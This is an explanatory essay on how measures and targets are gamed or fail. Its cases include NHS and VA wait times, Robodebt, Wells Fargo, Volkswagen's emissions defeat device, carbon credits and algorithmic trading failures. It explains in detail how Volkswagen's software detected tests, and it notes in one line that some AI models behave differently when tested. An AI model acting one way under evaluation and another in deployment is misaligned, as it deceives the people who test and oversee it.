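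*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up study, looked for the side effects critics had predicted. The targets reduced the average wait by 13 days. Hospitals treated more planned patients, with no apparent reduction in emergency care or in quality. Hospitals did improve their figures by suspending some patients from waiting lists or removing them, but Propper and colleagues found no sign that this harmed patients' health. Their measures would not have detected the missed eye appointments in Bristol, so the finding is more reassuring about hospital care in general than about any particular service.

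Official waiting times can also fall when patients' total waits do not. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of English patients between 2006 and 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but total time waiting for hospital care did not, because patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in tests and consultations before joining the list.

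The strongest evidence in favour of a target concerns deaths. Every English hospital faced the four-hour emergency target at once, so there were no hospitals without the target to compare them with. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) instead used a method called bunching. They found a large spike in departures from emergency departments right at four hours, and estimated how waits would have been distributed without the target. They then compared the treatment and survival of patients around the spike with what the estimated distribution implied.

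Affected patients waited 21 minutes less on average, and 14% fewer of them died within 30 days and 3% fewer within a year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculated that the target prevented around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life similar to treatments the NHS routinely funds.

The same study also found that doctors admitted more patients to hospital wards, apparently often just to end the measured wait, and these admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Yet deaths fell most among the groups whose waits fell most, and the decline did not vary with how much admissions rose, which suggests that shorter waits saved lives. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers noted that this comparison is not causal evidence. The mortality estimate also assumes that hospitals did not pick healthier patients to hurry through just before the deadline.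 The researchers tested this using patients' recorded characteristics and found little difference, though doctors may see things that the records leave out.

Other evidence is mixed. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) defended the four-hour target when NHS England planned to abolish it. The paper cited data from all English emergency departments that linked waits well beyond four hours to more deaths among admitted patients. Australia introduced a similar rule, which reduced overcrowding, but Open Forum reports that researchers could not settle whether it reduced deaths within 30 days.

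A spike at a target can therefore come from altered records or from a faster service. At the ambulance trusts it probably came from altered records. In emergency departments, at least some of the speedup must have been real if the mortality estimate is right, because altering records does not keep patients alive. In the multitask model's terms, treating patients sooner served both the measure and an unmeasured goal, their survival. The English targets seem to have done more good than harm, although they harmed some patients badly.

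### The veterans' waiting lists

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital system also set a target of seeing patients within 14 days, and most of the success its Phoenix hospital reported was false. The target appeared in staff performance contracts, and the hospital's director, Sharon Helman, made faster access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal".

The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) checked a random sample of 226 new patients' appointments. VA data showed that these veterans had waited an average of 24 days for their first primary care appointment, and that 43% had waited more than two weeks. The investigators reviewed the records and found that the average wait was 115 days, and that about 84% had waited more than two weeks.

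Most of the gap arose because the hospital counted a new patient's wait only from when staff created an appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list. Requests that staff had not entered did not count, and some staff kept printouts of them in their desks for days or weeks. The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), found about 1,400 veterans properly on the electronic list and over 3,500 more who were waiting but not on it. Of 79 staff interviewed, 30 said they had entered the wrong "desired date" for an appointment, which made the wait appear to be zero days. Eleven had "fixed" long waits, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

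Doctors had an incentive too, because part of their pay depended on the wait for their third-next open appointment. For new patients, that wait fell from 231 days in October 2012 to about 12 in August 2013. Some of the early fall was real, because the hospital moved patients with distant appointments to earlier ones. Much of the later fall came from holding back requests, and by August about 1,200 veterans were on the electronic list waiting for someone to schedule them. A manager also noticed that one doctor's early-morning slots mostly went unused, which kept that doctor's measured wait low.

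A whistleblower had alleged that 40 veterans died while waiting for care. The Inspector General's staff reviewed 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died, but could not conclude that the delays caused the deaths. They also opened investigations at 93 other VA sites and found that manipulation of waiting times was prevalent across the system.

The department had been warned many times before two Phoenix doctors, Samuel Foote and Katherine Mitchell, complained to investigators. The Inspector General had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, and a headquarters memorandum described inappropriate scheduling practices in 2010. In May 2013, a senior official waived the annual requirement for hospital directors to certify that they followed the scheduling rules. That July, a program analyst at the Phoenix hospital objected to celebrating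 short waits when veterans were waiting 6 to 20 weeks for staff to create the appointment. The department removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts only after the scandal became public.

Phoenix was much worse than the English hospitals, perhaps partly because gaming took far less effort there than honest work. Average waits were about eight times longer than the target, and closing that gap would have taken many more appointments, while a clerk could change a date in seconds. The staff who had to shorten the waits also decided when each wait began, which made gaming easier.

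### When the rule itself was wrong

Other agencies handed the judgement to a computer program. US federal agencies now report more than 3,600 uses of artificial intelligence (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*), but the best-documented failures involve older and much simpler software. Those failures came mainly from faulty rules, and front-line staff had little need to game a measure.

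Australia's welfare agency wanted to recover benefits from people who had understated their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures or totals for each job. A scheme later known as Robodebt divided the total evenly across fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, had no income for the other half and correctly claimed benefits. The average was $1,000 a fortnight, so the program counted $1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits and calculated a debt. The recipient then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

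The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) summarises the official inquiry's findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on calculating income. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not meet the legal requirements.

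The Robodebt scheme was formally subject to many checks. Recipients could ask the agency to reconsider a debt and then appeal to a tribunal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the roles of government lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme "but did not or could not". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. A successful appeal removed one person's debt but left the rule in place for everyone else, and the same problem will recur with copied AI agents.

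Recipients, front-line staff and legal aid lawyers raised the alarm publicly from late 2016. Averaging ended three years later, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The prime minister apologised in June 2020, and the inquiry reported in July 2023.

The main problem with Robodebt was a faulty rule, since honest staff following it would have raised the same debts. But something closer to gaming happened higher up in government. The government had promised large savings in its budget, and the proposal that went to cabinet left out the need to change the law. At that level, debts raised had become a proxy for money people owed.

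Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with higher penalties. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that searched for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases the program spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the program could find them guilty of fraud without any human decision. The agency was using a mismatch in the records or an unanswered message as a proxy for intent to deceive. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

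The rule MiDAS used to find fraud was also faulty. When the agency later reviewed the findings, 85% of the about 40,000 that the program had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the about 22,000 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what human review added, but a 44% error rate is still poor for a safeguard. Claimants had a right to appeal within 30 days, but many learned of the accusation only when the state began collecting the money. Lawyers for claimants raised the alarm and sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped fully automated findings that August, nearly two years after the launch. Refunds followed in 2017, but a settlement for damages came only in 2022.

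The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that a faulty rule can do great harm even with officials and judges involved throughout. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents had to pay a share of the cost. If a family could not prove it had paid its full share, officials reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document a payment of €200 might owe all €10,000. The tax authority was using a missing document or a small shortfall as a proxy for having no right to the allowance.

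From 2013 the authority also used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications officials should examine. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority later ruled that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not shown the reasons for a score, and so knew only that the model had rated the application as high risk.

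Parents could appeal to the courts, but for years the highest administrative court agreed that the law required full repayment. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for a group of the parents, began challenging the authority in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and that year one of the authority's own legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, warned in an internal memorandum that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act. Two members of parliament and a few journalists kept pressing, and in October 2019 the court reversed its interpretation of the law. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

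## How did firms profit from the gap between measure and goal?

When public bodies gamed their measures, officials mostly wanted to satisfy ministers or keep their jobs. A firm can also make money from the gap between a measure and a goal, because investors, regulators and buyers often rely on figures they cannot check. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff gamed the bank's own measure, and managers then passed the inflated figures on to investors.

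### Wells Fargo's unwanted accounts

Wells Fargo told investors that it grew by cross-selling, or selling existing customers more products that they wanted, needed and would use. It measured success by the average number of products per household and published this figure from at least 2000 until 2016. But in the Justice Department's 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the bank admitted that its retail division had pursued volume, often with little regard for what customers needed. The division's leaders raised sales targets nearly every year until 2013 and used sales to judge everyone from tellers to regional executives. By about 2010, people in various parts of the division thought the targets were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted.

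Thousands of Wells Fargo employees broke the law or sold products they knew customers would not use. Some forged signatures to open accounts, and others invented PINs to activate debit cards that nobody had ordered. Staff called this "gaming". The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) mentions a branch manager whose teenage daughter had 24 accounts and whose husband had 21. Employees who admitted misconduct often blamed pressure to meet targets and seldom mentioned bonuses. Their explanations may have been partly self-serving, but other evidence led the directors to the same view. Cutting bonuses alone would probably not have stopped the gaming, because many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing a target.

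From 2002 the bank also tracked the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit, but staff could influence this measure too. Employees moved a customer's money into the new account or deposited their own. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts, opened between 2011 and 2015, that staff might have funded in this way. The minimum standard for the funded share also became a target. Arizona's regional head told a district manager to keep branches above 87.5% and warned of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". Some employees also undermined customer surveys by entering false phone numbers so that the bank could not reach customers who might complain.

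Past sales set the base for new targets, as in the Soviet ratchet, but here this pushed staff to sell more instead of holding back. The base already included accounts that nobody used, so staff had to open even more of them to show growth.

These accounts cost the bank money to run, but they helped it impress investors. In 2013 the number of products per household rose by 0.11, and the bank announced a record. Of that increase, 0.04 came from counting a money-transfer product for the first time, and the rest came from accounts and products that had been inactive for at least a year. Growth in the figure also affected some executives' pay. Managers later developed a version that counted only products in use, and found that up to 10% of the counted accounts had gone unused in the previous year. They never published it, partly because they feared questions about past sales.

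Senior managers in the division had known about the gaming since at least 2002, when Wells Fargo fired a group of employees at a Colorado branch. Internal investigators counted 63 cases in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. By 2012 regional leaders regularly objected to the targets, but the head of the division would not fundamentally change them. The division's leaders blamed individual employees, and the bank fired about 1% of the division's workforce each year for sales misconduct. The chief executive, John Stumpf, welcomed that figure as evidence that nearly everyone else behaved properly. As the bank's directors pointed out, it covered only the people the bank had caught, and 1% every year adds up to a much larger share of the staff.

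The practice lasted at least 14 years. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed part of it in 2013, the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015, and settlements in September 2016 revealed its scale. The directors say they learned from the settlements that the bank had fired about 5,300 people. Wells Fargo's market value fell by about $7.8 billion after the settlements, and the bank abolished its sales targets. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to resolve federal investigations. Customers lost millions of dollars in improper fees and interest, and some had their credit ratings damaged.

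### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Volkswagen gamed its regulators' emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency and its Californian counterpart wanted cars to emit less nitrogen oxide, a common air pollutant. They measured emissions with a laboratory test in which a car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published speed profile. The main American test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres. Publishing the profile makes results comparable between manufacturers, but it also lets them know exactly what a test looks like.

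In a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department in 2017, Volkswagen admitted that its supervisors had realised by about 2006 that they could not design a diesel car that both met the new American emissions limits and sold well. Controlling nitrogen oxide had drawbacks for drivers. In the larger engines, for example, it used up so much fluid that the car would have needed a bigger tank, leaving less room in the boot. Engineers therefore wrote software, known in American law as a defeat device, that ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road.

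In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the method from the engine computer's code and technical documents. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within broad limits. If they were, it treated the drive as a test until something ruled that out. It then repeatedly compared the distance the car had covered with the upper and lower limits that each stored test profile gave for that elapsed time.

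Suppose a test requires a car to cover between five and six kilometres in the first ten minutes. A driver in heavy traffic who has covered only two kilometres cannot be following that test, so the software rules out that test's profile for the rest of the journey. Once the software had ruled out every stored profile, it switched the car to road mode. Later versions held ten profiles. The software also ruled out three of these if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from centre for about a second, because a car being tested on rollers does not need steering.

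Volkswagen's cars began every drive in test mode. This protected the company from discovery, because a car wrongly in test mode on the road only ran cleaner for a while. But the cars were not built to run that way for long. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. Volkswagen responded by using the steering check to detect tests more precisely. It installed the check in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

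Engineers objected in 2006, and a supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. Some objected again when the firm planned the steering check, but another supervisor approved it in 2013. By then two supervisors had told engineers to destroy a document that explained how the software worked.

The researchers who exposed the gap had expected to find clean cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to use diesel cars sold in America to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), who worked on the study. The project received only about $69,000 (slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road in the spring of 2013, and reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson,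 Carder and colleagues, 2014). On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20 (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

The measurements revealed the gap but not its cause. For more than a year, Volkswagen employees gave regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns, and offered repairs that left the cause hidden. Regulators then threatened to withhold the certificates that Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. The company admitted to the defeat device two weeks later. Around the same time, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

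Volkswagen had sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States since 2009. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the penalties were a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. The Local reported that these came on top of $17.5 billion in other payments by the company.

Recognising a test can take much less effort than Volkswagen put in. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors used running air conditioning in its Cadillacs as a sign that no test was under way, because testers left it off. Contag and colleagues also found that a Fiat model cleaned its exhaust less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as standard tests last. Fiat's parent company had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test. Any standard test that the tested system can recognise has the same weakness,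 and some AI models also behave differently when tested.

### Why subprime default models stopped working

The statistical models that investors used to judge American subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with poor credit, could fail even if lenders reported every figure honestly. Investors wanted loans that borrowers would repay, but they could not interview the borrowers. They relied on the models to predict defaults from "hard" information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer could also learn "soft" information that was difficult to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's job was secure.

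While lenders kept their loans, they had good reason to use both kinds of information. As they sold more loans to investors, a practice called securitisation, soft information became less valuable to them. A loan to a borrower with an insecure job and a good credit score sold for the same price as a loan to a safer borrower with the same score.

Suppose half of all applicants with a certain score are safe, with a 4% chance of default, and half are risky, with a 20% chance. A careful lender checks for things the score does not measure and rejects most of the risky applicants, so 90% of its loans go to safe borrowers. The default rate for that score is then 5.6%, and a model fitted to these loans predicts that rate. If the lender stops checking and accepts everyone, the default rate rises to 12%, but the model still predicts 5.6% because the borrowers' scores have not changed.

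Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, looked for this effect in securitised subprime loans issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation increased, lenders came to set interest rates using only the variables they reported to investors. A model fitted to loans from a period of low securitisation failed on later loans. Rajan and colleagues also reported, in an earlier version of the paper, that the model systematically predicted too few defaults among the borrowers for whom soft information mattered most.

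Falling house prices also raised defaults and may have hit the same borrowers hardest, so the change in screening cannot account for all the later losses. The interest rates are better evidence of that change. Lenders set them when they made the loans, so later falls in house prices cannot explain why the rates stopped reflecting soft information.

Lenders were in the best position to know what they had stopped checking. Investors could see that lenders were keeping fewer of their loans, but the models did not account for how this changed lenders' incentives. *Statistical Default Models and Incentives*, a shorter paper by the same economists, reports that predictions were especially poor from August 2007. By then the problem had been growing for years, and it ended only when the market for these loans collapsed. The losses from the modelling error are hard to separate from the wider losses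 of the financial crisis, which also had other causes.

Goodhart's original observation about monetary policy describes this case well. Testing the model on a new sample of old loans would not have revealed the problem, because the model fitted those loans. Investors needed to follow recent loans closely or make lenders keep a share of the risk.

### Making more waste in order to destroy it

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22, a refrigerant also used to make non-stick plastics. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories could burn the gas cheaply and earn a tradable credit in the treaty's carbon markets for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they kept out of the atmosphere. Governments wanted lower emissions, but the credits rewarded the quantity of gas destroyed.

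A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year might also produce 200 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste and earn 2.34 million credits by burning it. If it ran the process less carefully and produced 300 tonnes of waste, it would earn 3.51 million credits. The credits thus invited a cobra effect, because this change could increase total emissions. The factory would only be burning extra gas that it chose to make, while the buyers of the extra 1.17 million credits may emit that many more tonnes of carbon dioxide.

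Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, examined factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or SF6, both powerful greenhouse gases. Every such project in Russia raised its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the increase. The factories had long been able to make more waste, but they did so on this scale only when it became profitable.

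The factories could do all this openly. Operators reported how much waste the factories produced, and auditors checked the reports. The measure was accurate because the factories did destroy the gas. Stricter audits of the quantities would therefore not have helped. A better remedy was to limit credits to the amount of waste a factory had produced before the scheme began, or to require factories to burn the gas.

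The Russian credits covered emissions from 2008 to 2012. The European Union, the largest buyer of Kyoto credits, barred HFC-23 credits from its own carbon market from 2013, which removed much of the demand. The main harm was to the climate, because the surplus credits allowed extra emissions. Buyers also overpaid for the real reductions. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that HFC-23 credits from developing countries would cost about €4.7 billion, although capturing and destroying the gas would have cost less than €100 million.

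### Are notorious cases a fair sample?

These cases are well documented because they went badly wrong. Most firms that pay or earn by a measure do useful work, as the windscreen company did, and don't prompt inquiries. Even in 2012, more than three-quarters of Wells Fargo's new accounts received a deposit, although some of those deposits were fake. We therefore can't estimate how often measures fail by counting scandals. The count is also biased in the other direction because it leaves out firms that nobody caught, and economists estimate that much corporate fraud goes undetected. Volkswagen might have avoided detection for longer if a small research project had chosen different cars.

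Checking a whole group of firms, including those under no suspicion, gives a better estimate. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions. According to the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. Many manufacturers said that legal exemptions allowed them to reduce emissions controls in certain conditions. The gap between test and road was normal for the industry, although Volkswagen's deception was unusual. The firmware study by Contag and colleagues found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 software files, but this is not a similar estimate because the researchers deliberately collected files from the Volkswagen group.

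Banking has no equally good figure. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reported that regulators had prompted dozens of firms to examine their own sales practices. A bank may not investigate itself thoroughly, so a report of no problems would be weaker evidence than an independent road test.

The objection applies less to comparisons over time within a single case. The share of Wells Fargo's new accounts that received a deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as targets became harder to meet. It then rose above 95% by 2016, as the bank eased its targets and paid more attention to misconduct. Because both changes happened together, we cannot tell how much each contributed to the rise. A case that people notice at its worst is also likely to improve somewhat by chance. The Russian evidence avoids this last problem because Schneider and Kollmuss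 included every project in the country of the type they studied.

A single case can also disprove a claim that some safeguard is always enough. Wells Fargo had internal investigators, a second measure of quality and managers who objected, yet its staff opened unauthorised accounts for 14 years. Auditors and accurate data were not enough at the Russian factories either. An overseer can't learn from either case how likely a new measure is to fail. To estimate that, somebody has to check a representative group of firms against the real goal, as the European governments did when they tested diesel cars outside the laboratory.

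## How did trading and pricing algorithms fail?

Trading algorithms can cause large losses in minutes, whereas the failures at agencies and firms usually developed over years, so people inside had time to notice and object. These programs decide when to buy or sell, or split a large order into many small ones, and by 2010 they did much of the trading in American markets. Exchanges record every trade, so investigators could reconstruct the worst failures almost second by second.

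### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The fall began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Liquidity, or how much people can trade without moving the price, was therefore already low when the crash began.

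MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the summary of a joint investigation by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale was taking. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The company had made a similar sale within the previous year, using manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

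The program used trading volume as a proxy for liquidity. On an ordinary day this is reasonable, because sellers can usually find buyers easily when many people are trading. But volume can also be high when no one wants to keep what they buy. If a contract changes hands five times in a minute, volume rises by five, although at most one new investor has decided to hold it.

The program's own sales could also speed it up. Suppose other trading comes to *V* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times, counting the first sale. If the program's pace *S* settles down, it must equal 9% of the total:

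*S* = 0.09(*V* + *nS*), which gives *S* = 0.09*V* / (1 − 0.09*n*)

With *V* at 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute if each buyer keeps them, about 1,640 if each contract changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, its selling rate never levels off. Real trading is more complicated, but the formula shows how resales could make the program sell faster without any new investors buying.

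High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and hold little overnight, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and the fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheaper E-minis while selling the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

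The fast traders then began passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The buy orders waiting in the market fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then stabilised and began to rise. The program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly.

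Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. Each pause made sense for the individual firm, but many firms paused at once and a significant number then withdrew altogether. Some orders to sell at any price met only "stub quotes", token offers that market makers post far from the real price to satisfy a duty to keep quoting. Shares traded for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price.

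*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) gives a more qualified explanation than early accounts, which often blamed high-frequency traders. The researchers used the three days before the crash to classify more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour, and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. They then measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings changed with prices. As prices fell on 6 May, this relationship was not significantly different from the earlier days, but it did change for the slower market makers.

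The fast traders' usual behaviour was enough to make them unhelpful in a crisis. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They were also quick to trade just before prices moved. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34% of the sales that filled a waiting buy order, but 55% of those made just before the best available price dropped. Keeping small holdings and reselling quickly does little harm when there are enough other buyers, but on 6 May there were too few.

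It is less clear how much of the crash the fund company's program caused. In the 13 minutes before the pause, some longer-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts net, while others bought only about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same way, but many were reacting to the falling price. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never sold directly into waiting buy orders, but Kirilenko and colleagues note that two other economists found that about half of its orders did. The US government later alleged that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed by placing large orders he meant to cancel, but his part in the crash is disputed. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

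The crash resulted mainly from the way trading programs interacted. The fund company had chosen a poor rule, but that rule could have sold the same contracts harmlessly in a calmer market, and testing it against recorded prices would not have shown how other programs would respond to it. Volume failed as a proxy for liquidity without anyone gaming it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, the failure was both extremal, because volume stopped tracking liquidity under stress, and causal, because selling raised the volume that the program was following.

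### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Two years later, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its own software. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the program might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It needed a counter to stop it from sending too many orders.

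The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that made Power Peg stop to another part of the software. They did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer have stopped when it should. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag (a marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old code everywhere, which should have made reusing the flag safe.

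A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but not the eighth. Knight's procedures did not require anyone to check the work. On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the program and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

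When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass the information on. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%.

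Senior staff saw the trouble almost immediately but did not know its cause. The unwanted shares were piling up in an account that held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The screen staff used to watch Knight's positions did not show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While the system was still trading, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old code then ran on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

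This failure came purely from a faulty rule. The program did what its code specified, the loss did not depend on other traders' reactions, and Knight gained nothing from it. The mistake on the eighth server was trivial, and the SEC found that a simple second check could have caught it. It became a disaster because Knight had never considered what would happen if this program went wrong. Knight's compliance staff had judged the firm's controls adequate in 2011, but their review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. That October, another trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders.

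Knight paid $12 million to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC (2013), this was its first case under a 2010 rule that required brokers to control the risks of their market access. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, and the risk of such a loss had not been enough to make the firm careful.

### Citigroup's mistyped order

Citigroup's London trading business had far more checks than Knight, but a huge mistaken order still got past them. On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system prepared to sell about $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

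The trader did check the size of the order. The field they looked at should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the data feed that supplied the price was unavailable. The system substituted a price of −1, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets. So the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

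A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a second British regulator, reports that 65 were hard blocks, which automatically stopped part of the order. The trader could dismiss all the others with one click, without reading them, and did so. One warning should have given the order's total value, but it reported that the value could not be found because market data were missing. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining shares, and the trader clicked "OK".

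Most of the order never became available for sale, as the FCA's figures show.

| What happened | Orders for individual shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader loaded the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended others after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
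| The remaining orders stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks removed more than half the order's value, but they applied to each company's shares separately, with a limit of $2 billion per company. The system had no hard limit on an order's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, but the bank had never extended it to London. According to the FCA, a limit like this would have stopped the whole order. The execution system also had a check that suspended sales of a share after its price had moved by a set percentage, but it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

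The pace of selling probably also limited the damage. The trader had chosen a program that spread the sale over the day, so Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. That was about 24 times the intended amount but only 0.3% of the mistaken order. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

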